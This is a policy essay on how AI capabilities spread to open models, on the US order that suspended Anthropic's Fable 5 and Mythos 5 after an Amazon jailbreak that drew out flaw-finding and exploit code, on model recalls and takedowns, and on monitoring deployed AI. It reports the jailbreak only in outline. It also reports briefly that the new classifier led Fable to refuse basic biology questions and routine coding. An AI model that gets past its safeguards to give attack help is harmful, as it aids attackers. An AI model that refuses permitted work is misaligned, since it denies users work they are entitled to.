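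These results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests. The testers also switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer could not have got the same help from them. Still, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that Kimi K3 was more reliable than earlier open models but produced no verified solutions in the hardest set.

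A model can score far below the frontier and still be only a few months behind. A model with a three-month lag will look much weaker if the frontier has just jumped than it would after a quiet period. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had judged in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had been five months earlier. They work at Anthropic, which competes with open models, but Epoch AI's findings broadly support them. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

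### The falling price of a given ability

A capability can also spread because it becomes cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $28 in six months and about $8 in a year.

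Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye found a drop of 66% per quarter at first and 32% per quarter two years later. At those rates, the price of a $100 task would fall to about $12 in six months if the ability were new, but only to about $46 if it were two years old. One possible reason is that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra until competitors arrive.

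The exact rate at which prices are falling is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that they fall five- to tenfold a year, so a $100 task would cost $10 to $20 after a year. Other estimates it cites range from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Some of the decline may be temporary if AI companies are selling at a loss. Benchmark prices also leave out the cost of checking and correcting an AI's work, which may fall more slowly.

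None of Roodman and Bye's five benchmarks measures hacking, but AISI's cost figures suggest hacking is getting cheaper too. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5, which was five months older. This comparison probably exaggerates the trend, since a cheaper closed model might have solved the same tasks.

These are prices for running a model, whereas the access effect concerns the cost of training one. A criminal who could never afford to train a model may easily afford $28 to run one, and if the model is open, that price may be the main obstacle left.

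### How a capability gets from one developer to another

Pilz and colleagues' basic model covers independent development, in which a second developer trains its own model once it can afford to. It does not easily account for how close Chinese developers have stayed to the frontier. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If costs fell 3.6-fold a year and nothing else mattered, that roughly sevenfold disadvantage would mean a lag of about 18 months.

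One explanation is that training efficiency has improved much faster for language models than it did for image classification. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* proposes a rate that would cut the predicted lag to about six months, though at least one reader thinks this estimate is too high. The lag calculation is crude in any case, because no single developer uses all the chips in its country.

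Another explanation is that developers learn from each other. Some methods spread through publication. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, though it disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Other methods spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model immediately without repeating the expensive training run.

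Distillation works on hosted models too, since it needs only their answers. A developer sends the hosted model many prompts, selects the best answers and trains its own model to imitate them, which is cheaper than discovering how to produce them from scratch. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so any such distillation must have happened within weeks.

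A distilled model can learn only from answers the original model gives. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking, since Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks. This is plausible, but the poor hacking results may also have a simpler explanation. Hacking ability at the frontier had just jumped, and Moonshot may not have trained its model much for hacking.

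Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do, including what the provider's outer filters were hiding. A competitor or a government could close the gap immediately this way without publishing anything, so the measured lag for open models would not change.

### What could lengthen the lag

Limits on chips would slow independent development. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. But how much the limits add to the lag depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Halving a developer's computing power would set it back about six and a half months if the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell 3.6-fold a year, but only about two months if it fell 60-fold. The delay also depends on developers not getting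 around the limits, and Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls.

Chip limits also reduce how many copies of a large model people can run, even after anyone can download it. The lag does not reflect this effect, which would do more to slow mass adoption than to stop a small group that can rent a few machines.

Providers can make distillation harder by looking for accounts that send suspiciously systematic prompts, limiting how much each customer can use or hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. But a distiller is hard to tell from a large customer, especially if it spreads its requests over thousands of accounts. If The Decoder's explanation is right, filters on dangerous answers also keep those answers out of competitors' training data. GLM-5.3's progress suggests that this would delay the spread of hacking skills by months at most.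 Once one developer publishes a strong open model, others can distil it and no one can cut them off.

Open developers could also hold back their best models for safety, for profit or because their government requires it. The measured lag would then grow even if the developers' technical ability did not change.

### Availability and adoption

A capability is available when people can get it and afford to run it, and adopted when they use it. DeepSeek-R1 was only about four months behind the frontier when it came out in January 2025, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. This is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than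 40 trillion tokens a day by August, about twice the volume that OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

The lags and price estimates are evidence of availability. Download counts also mostly show availability, because someone can download a model and never use it, or download it once and serve a million customers. Token volumes are better evidence of adoption, but they don't show whether the models' work was useful. Surveys of particular professions can help with that. Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, which excludes authors who didn't disclose their use.

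Availability matters most for hacking or biological weapons, where the danger comes from the worst users. Job losses, monoculture and dependence on AI result from adoption, so the release of an open model three months behind the frontier is of fairly little use to a labour ministry estimating how many people will lose work this year.

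## Can a deployed model be withdrawn?

A government that discovers a dangerous capability after a model is deployed may try to have the model withdrawn. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two hosted models worldwide within five hours of a written order from the US government. The government could not have had a model switched off this way if thousands of people had already downloaded it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

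Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Anthropic made only Fable, which had stronger safeguards, available to the public (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

On Thursday evening Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and hosts its models, called government officials about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

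Anthropic left the models up. At 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

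Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Freifeld of Reuters. The letter contained no details of how that might happen. Anthropic worked out from conversations with officials that the jailbreak had prompted the order.

The order applied to two named models, so Anthropic's other models stayed available. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* reports that Cisco and the security company Dragos also kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had invited the European Union's cybersecurity agency to join its programme for vetted partners, but told it on the day of the order that it would not get access.

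In the first of two steps to restore access, Lutnick let Anthropic make Mythos 5 available again on 26 June to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable remained unavailable.

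On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order, and Fable came back the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

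Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after Fable's return, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding requests would go to a weaker model.

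### A new use of export law

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The Commerce Department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. This was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

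According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter cited two legal provisions. One covers exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The first provision is an odd basis for an order that also cut off Canadian programmers and British hospitals.

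Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face. But he noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and there would have been little need for the bill if existing law already covered such access.

The order soon met resistance. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress asked Lutnick whether the department had carried out the consultation that the law requires for emerging technologies. They also asked what tests it had relied on, whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic had to do to get access restored. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, sued the government on 23 June over the loss of access.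 Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

### The dispute over the order

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, presented the order as a reluctant last resort. By his account, a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because none surpassed Mythos. Some outsiders thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

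Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws. It argued that no company can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling models for flaws this small would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders ask every day. More than 100 technology executives signed a letter calling for an end to the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They complained that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify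 it".

US allies were more worried about being cut off. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on a few American providers and called for alternatives (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The European Commission accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but objected to treating trusted partners like everyone else (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). French president Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that such models can be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday).

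A week before the order, the White House issued a memorandum meant to stop any company or adversary from disabling an AI system the US military depends on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Washington then made Anthropic do much the same to allied governments. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* describes a smaller precedent from 2019, when Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an executive order from President Trump.

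### What the shutdown achieved

The Fable case shows that a government can stop a hosted model within hours if it has power over the provider and the provider obeys. There is much less evidence that stopping Fable made anyone safer.

Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same attack demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anyone who lost access to Fable on Friday night could have switched to one of these the next day. If 1,000 people had been using Fable for this kind of hacking and 95% of them could switch to an equally good model, the shutdown would have stopped only 50.

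Anthropic has an interest in this result, but independent experts who examined the jailbreak reached similar conclusions. The government may have had unpublished evidence. Amazon's technique might also have been a first step towards a more serious jailbreak, in which case acting early was reasonable. But nobody has published figures on attacks prevented, and Fable was available so briefly that there would be little to compare them with.

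The case for suspending Mythos 5 is different, because vetted partners were the only outsiders who had it. Suspending it cut off criminals only if they could get in through one of those partners. It also deprived the partners of a tool for finding flaws before attackers found them.

The order did change how Anthropic behaved. The company had refused to withdraw Fable when officials asked, but under the order it built the new classifier, promised the government earlier access to future models and set aside computing power for official testing. It is hard to judge whether this was worth 18 days without the models, partly because the government could have tried something milder first, such as giving Anthropic a week to block the technique while Fable stayed available.

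The order could also have been narrower if Anthropic had been able to tell its users apart. A provider that verifies customers' identities can cut off one country, or one group of suspicious accounts, without affecting everyone else. Those checks would somewhat reduce users' privacy, so they are easier to justify for the most dangerous models than for an ordinary chatbot.

### When people depend on a model

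Fable's users had only three days to get used to it. Withdrawing an older model is harder, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers complained.

OpenAI tried again in 2026, announcing on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, with 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas to another model. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o by then, but ChatGPT had roughly 900 million weekly users that month, so this could have meant about 900,000 people.

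Some users were deeply attached to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to save it. About 27% showed an emotional bond with the model, and 6% showed both a bond and a practical dependence on it. One user described losing the model without notice as "a huge blow to business". Because the posts came from a protest, they can't show how a typical user felt.

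Users objected to how OpenAI removed the model as well as to losing it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,000 posts from the campaign by theme. Some posts were complaints about the length of notice, the pace of retirement and the quality of the replacements. Almost 10% of the posts concerned users' rights and the limits of a provider's power.

Users' attachment to a harmful model could also make it harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If such a model reinforced some users' delusions, those users might fight hardest to keep it.

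Even the second retirement was incomplete. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but developers can still use it through the company's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users had already started building their own versions before the February deadline.

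Businesses can have more trouble than individuals, because one model may be running inside many of their systems. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the executives' letter, told Hendrix (2026) in the interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* that he expected severe failures around the world if Opus 4.8 were suddenly withdrawn. Companies had already built the model into their products. Most companies have no automatic way to switch to another provider. Those that do often haven't tested whether their instructions work on the replacement.

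A government could make withdrawing a model less disruptive by requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to keep a tested backup. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same model to sort urgent cases. If 200 have a working backup, an overnight shutdown leaves 800 without the tool, but if 950 have one, it leaves only 50. With fewer hospitals affected, officials could justify withdrawing the model on weaker evidence.

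The backup may be an open-weight model, though. Stamos cited the security engineer Niels Provos, who argues that companies will now want one because they can't count on American providers. If he is right, each shutdown of a hosted model would push some customers towards open-weight models, which nobody can switch off.

### Recalls of cars and medical devices

Regulators have more experience with recalling software in cars. In the United States, a recall can be a software update that the manufacturer sends out while owners keep using their cars. Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 because its Full Self-Driving software could behave unsafely at junctions, for example by going straight on from a turn-only lane. That December it recalled just over 2 million because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. It delivered both fixes over the air.

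Reaching every car did not guarantee that the fix worked. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into the larger recall after updated cars had further crashes. Owners had to opt in to one part of the update, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of them, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices that had not been clinically validated were more likely to be recalled. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures.

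*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports a separate, slightly lower count of 43 recalled devices out of 903. Half of those recalls came more than 1.2 years after approval. A tool that reads 1,000 scans a day would read about 440,000 in that time, and even a perfect recall could not undo the diagnoses it had missed.

Few of these recalls permanently removed a product. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that only a few approved AI devices had formally left the market. Most manufacturers presumably corrected the fault or replaced the faulty version, as providers of hosted models normally do.

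Grounding an aircraft differs from the Fable case mainly in the process. When the US aviation regulator grounds a Boeing aircraft, Stamos observes, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again. The regulator has written rules and staff inside Boeing's factories. Anthropic received a letter on a Friday evening and had no published standard to meet. Such a standard is harder to write for a chatbot, which has thousands of uses, than for a car's braking system, which has one. But Anthropic has started drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. A government could use a similar scale to decide when a fix is enough and when a model must be withdrawn.

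### Removing a model that people have downloaded

A downloaded model keeps working after a takedown because it doesn't need to connect to its developer. Tesla, by contrast, can update a car because the car keeps connecting to the company.

The company Runway published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, in October 2022. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, the huge collection that had supplied the model's training data. They recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless those models had safeguards. Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in late August 2024 and described this as the planned retirement of a model it no longer maintained. Other users then uploaded a copy of the same weights to Hugging Face.

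After the removal, programs that fetched the weights from Runway's page stopped working until someone pointed them to another copy. Hugging Face let the mirror stay, so we can learn less from this case about what a determined host could do. A host can compare new uploads with the files it has removed and block exact copies, but a user can get round this by changing the weights slightly.

Pressure on one host can also move models to another. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site where people share adapted image models, banned models designed to depict real people. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

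How much a takedown achieves depends on the type of harm. Suppose 10,000 people each use a model to make ten fake sexual images a month, and removing the model deters 80% of them. The number of images falls from 100,000 a month to 20,000, which spares many victims even though copies of the model are still available. If the danger is that one skilled group will use the model to attack a power grid, the same takedown may achieve nothing, because the group needs only one copy and is motivated to find it.

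### Pressure points after release

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chips whose serial numbers inspectors can track. Software has few of these. But many people who use an open-weight model still rely on a company to find it, run it or make money from it, and a government can pressure those companies.

| Company | What it can stop | What it can't reach |
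|---|---|---|
| Site that hosts model weights | Easy downloads by new users | Private copies, mirrors and file sharing |
| Company that runs open models for customers | Use by customers without their own hardware | Users with their own chips or a foreign provider |
| Company that rents out computing power | Large-scale use, if it checks its customers | Smaller models on ordinary computers |
| Payment firm | Services that charge for a model's output | Free services and private use |

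These companies matter most for the largest models. Stamos noted that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 is too big for normal home computers but cheap to use through several providers, including in American data centres. If the US government ordered those providers to stop running it, many American businesses would lose access overnight, much as Fable's customers did. A criminal could still use a provider in another country.

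A company that sells access to a particular model knows which model it is running, but one that rents out bare machines may not, because the customer installs the software. To enforce a ban, the rental company would have to inspect what customers do, which many would resist for good reasons, or look for warning signs, such as a new customer suddenly renting dozens of powerful chips.

Payment firms have even less information about the models, but they can hurt a business by refusing to process its payments, such as a website that charges people to turn photographs into fake nudes. This doesn't stop people from making the same images at home for free. It also gives private companies a say over lawful material, since they may drop a whole site to avoid trouble, with no court to check their decision.

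Developers can reduce demand for an old model by releasing a better and safer one. Most people will switch because they want the improvements, but those who keep using the old model may be the ones who want what the developer removed.

Researchers are also trying to make the safeguards in model weights survive later attempts to remove them. If they succeed, open-weight models released with these safeguards could keep some lasting protection when people copy them. Copies that people have already downloaded would not gain this protection.

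## Can governments see what deployed AI is doing?

US officials learned about the Fable jailbreak because Amazon called them. Companies are unlikely to report slower harms, such as hiring software that rejects good applicants because of their names, because no single company sees enough of the harm. To find such harms, governments need post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting evidence on how people use released AI and what effects it has. Governments can now learn a fair amount about who uses AI and for what, but much less about its effects.

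### Three layers of information

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides evidence about deployed AI into three kinds. Integration information covers which companies have built a model into their products, and in which industries and places. Application usage covers what people do with those products. Incident and impact information covers accidents, near misses and wider effects on society.

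Different organisations hold each layer. In one of the paper's examples, recruiters use AI to screen CVs, which can lead them to discriminate against applicants with certain names.

| Layer | Who usually holds it | What it could reveal about CV screening |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | The model's host, which runs it on servers | Many recruitment products rely on the same model |
| Application usage | The company that makes the application | Employers use it to rank CVs, and usually follow the ranking |
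| Incidents and impacts | Employers, applicants and outside researchers | Applicants with some names get fewer interviews than equally qualified people |

Suppose 300 employers use products built on one model, and equally qualified applicants have a 10% chance of an interview if they have one kind of name and 8% if they have another. If each employer has 50 applicants from each group, it would expect to interview five from the first and four from the second, a gap that could easily be chance. Across all 300 employers, the expected totals are 1,500 and 1,200, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

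But nobody would think to pool these employers' records without knowing that they shared a model. Investigators would also need the application data to find out whether the model's ranking or the recruiters caused the gap. If the ranking caused it, the developer of a hosted model could correct it for all 300 employers, whereas a complaint from one applicant might change only one employer's behaviour.

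Some companies operate at several layers. OpenAI develops and hosts the models behind ChatGPT and also runs the application. When Duolingo built a language-learning product on GPT-4, both Duolingo and OpenAI received the learners' messages, but customers often expect a host not to inspect or use such data.

Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could start requesting, including the number of users, usage by industry and region, the purposes of requests and how often applications give a model tools such as a web browser. They also suggest collecting minutes of downtime, which matters more as people come to rely on AI. Britain's financial regulator already monitors downtime at payment companies. Counts of refused requests and closed accounts would help show the scale of misuse, but collecting them could encourage companies to detect less of it.

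### What developers publish

Anthropic (2026) samples conversations with Claude every day for its Economic Index and labels them with an automated classifier. Earlier editions used samples from a single week. In the June edition, personal use rose from around 35% of chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A regulator might care more about how much work people delegate to AI. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

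OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which uses data from the same project, reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task when they use it for work. The project covers only accounts that individuals manage, so it leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex.

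One company's data can misrepresent AI use as a whole. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) compares usage figures from several services. Computing and mathematical work made up 6.5% of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, about 36% with Claude and ChatGPT, and 58% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many developers. Some of the range arises because the studies covered different periods and classified work differently. Still, a labour ministry that relied on data from just one of these services could badly misjudge which occupations use AI most.

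Developers also report on misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their behaviour to a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. It found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. But it chose accounts it had enough detail to study, so the results don't measure how common each technique is.

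Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse. Defenders can learn about new methods from these reports, but the reports are a poor guide to trends. A fall in banned accounts could mean that there were fewer attackers, that the company had become worse at catching them, or that attackers had moved to open-weight models.

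### Surveys of businesses and the public

Governments can also ask people directly, though the answers depend a lot on how the question is worded. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) reports that every Fortune 500 company was using AI systems such as GPT-4 by March 2024. In February 2024, the US Census Bureau found that 5.4% of businesses used AI. Both figures can be right, because most businesses are small and the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about AI used in any business function, and the share rose from roughly 10% to roughly 17%, presumably mostly because of the new wording.

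Surveys can measure attitudes that usage data don't show. In an Oxford Internet Institute survey of UK adults, 67% said they trusted language models for information about health. A health ministry could use this result to decide whether to test chatbots' medical advice. To find out whether trust is growing, it would have to repeat the question for years, ideally starting before most people had formed habits.

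Ordinary national surveys also include too few unusual users to reveal much about them. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain, AISI found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so every day. That 4% is only about 80 people, too few to compare, say, teenagers with pensioners. Governments that want to study the groups most at risk need to recruit extra people from them.

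### What AISI's societal resilience team monitors

AISI has a team that tracks how people use advanced AI and assesses the risks for the British government. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, published in July 2025, gives the team four priorities:

- dependence on AI for critical decisions, such as running energy grids;
- emotional dependence on chatbots;
- fraud and other crime;
- instability in the financial system.

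The team maps where people use AI, studies who is vulnerable, develops ways to track risks and tests possible remedies. It is also interested in AI's effects on jobs, education, healthcare and justice.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, includes the emotional-support survey and a test of dependence. Researchers followed an online community for users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, when the service went down. Posts rose to more than 30 times their normal hourly rate, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or disturbed sleep. The posts show that some users suffer when a service disappears, but not how common such dependence is, because people who post during an outage are probably more attached than most.

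AISI also surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters about the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research election topics in the week before the vote. AISI then ran an experiment comparing people who used a chatbot to research political issues with people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true information and less misinformation, by almost the same amount. This is reassuring about a single session of research, but it is little evidence about the effects of getting political news from a chatbot for years.

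The team's largest published dataset covers the tools AI agents use, which are small pieces of software that let a model do things such as read a calendar, send an email or move money. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted the tools by what they did, and 14 human experts checked samples of its work. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse information, rose from 27% of downloads to 65%.

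AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, which wants early warning of changes in the financial system. Stein found that the number of MCP servers (packages of tools) that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment can be impossible to reverse. Public tools can give regulators some notice of what is coming. For example, a developer published an unofficial Google Calendar tool about four months before Anthropic added one to Claude and about eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT.

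Downloads are only a rough measure of use, and Stein had download data for about a fifth of the servers. Companies' private tools don't appear in the data. The method also works less well for general tools such as web browsers, which an agent could use to order groceries or empty a bank account. General tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads.

AISI has also looked at how much AI speeds up common workplace tasks, in a pilot study it published with the government's Future of Work Unit in February 2026.

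### Whether AI is costing people jobs

Governments keep better records of employment than of most things AI might affect, so jobs are a good test of how well they can monitor AI's effects. Two well-known studies from 2025 reached quite different results.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare occupations that were more and less exposed to AI. After adjusting for changes that affected each company as a whole, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed ones. They found no such fall among older workers in the exposed occupations.

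In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found almost no effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

The two teams measured different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could detect jobs that employers never filled, but they inferred exposure to AI from occupation and didn't know who used it. Humlum and Vestergaard knew who used AI, but they mainly compared people who already had jobs. Their data also ended in 2024, while the American data ran to mid-2025.

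The American result could also have other causes. Interest rates had risen, and technology companies were hiring less after a boom during the pandemic. The pattern remained when the researchers left out technology companies, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

More recent evidence from companies also suggests that the effect appears first in hiring. In the 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as the company used more agents. By August, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

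Neither study represents the whole economy, because Anthropic's customers are not typical companies and Anthropic itself is even less typical. A fast-growing company can also hire more juniors even as their share of hires falls. For example, if a company goes from 30 juniors among 100 hires to 50 among 200, the junior share falls from 30% to 25%, but the company hires 20 more juniors.

Still, these findings suggest that governments should track hiring by age and occupation as well as layoffs. If 100 people leave a company of 1,000 in a year and it replaces only 50, it shrinks by 5% without laying anyone off, and the decline would not show up in layoff figures.

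Asking workers what they expect is faster but less reliable. In its June report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, slightly below the normal rate of job loss in the United States. Only 38% of that group gave AI as a reason. Respondents were more worried about others, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

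Governments could get better evidence by linking AI use to payroll records across the economy, as Humlum and Vestergaard did for 11 occupations. Stein and colleagues note that Britain's Office for National Statistics already has legal power to make businesses answer its surveys. The office could ask a sample of businesses which AI products they use and when they started, then compare their later hiring with that of similar businesses.

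### What stays out of sight

When people run open-weight models privately, no developer or host has records of their use. Download counts show which models are popular but not what people do with them. Less is hidden when a model needs rented servers, because the host could keep records. Surveys can also reach private users, but only help if they answer honestly, and people using the models for fraud have little reason to.

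With hosted models, the main problem is that companies choose what to publish. OpenAI's public map ranks countries by messages per person, so if Peru moves up, its officials can't tell from the rank alone how much usage has grown. Stein and colleagues warn that voluntary reporting also depends on goodwill, so governments may learn most about the companies that cooperate most. Legal duties to report would reduce this bias, but officials would still need to know which figures to ask for.

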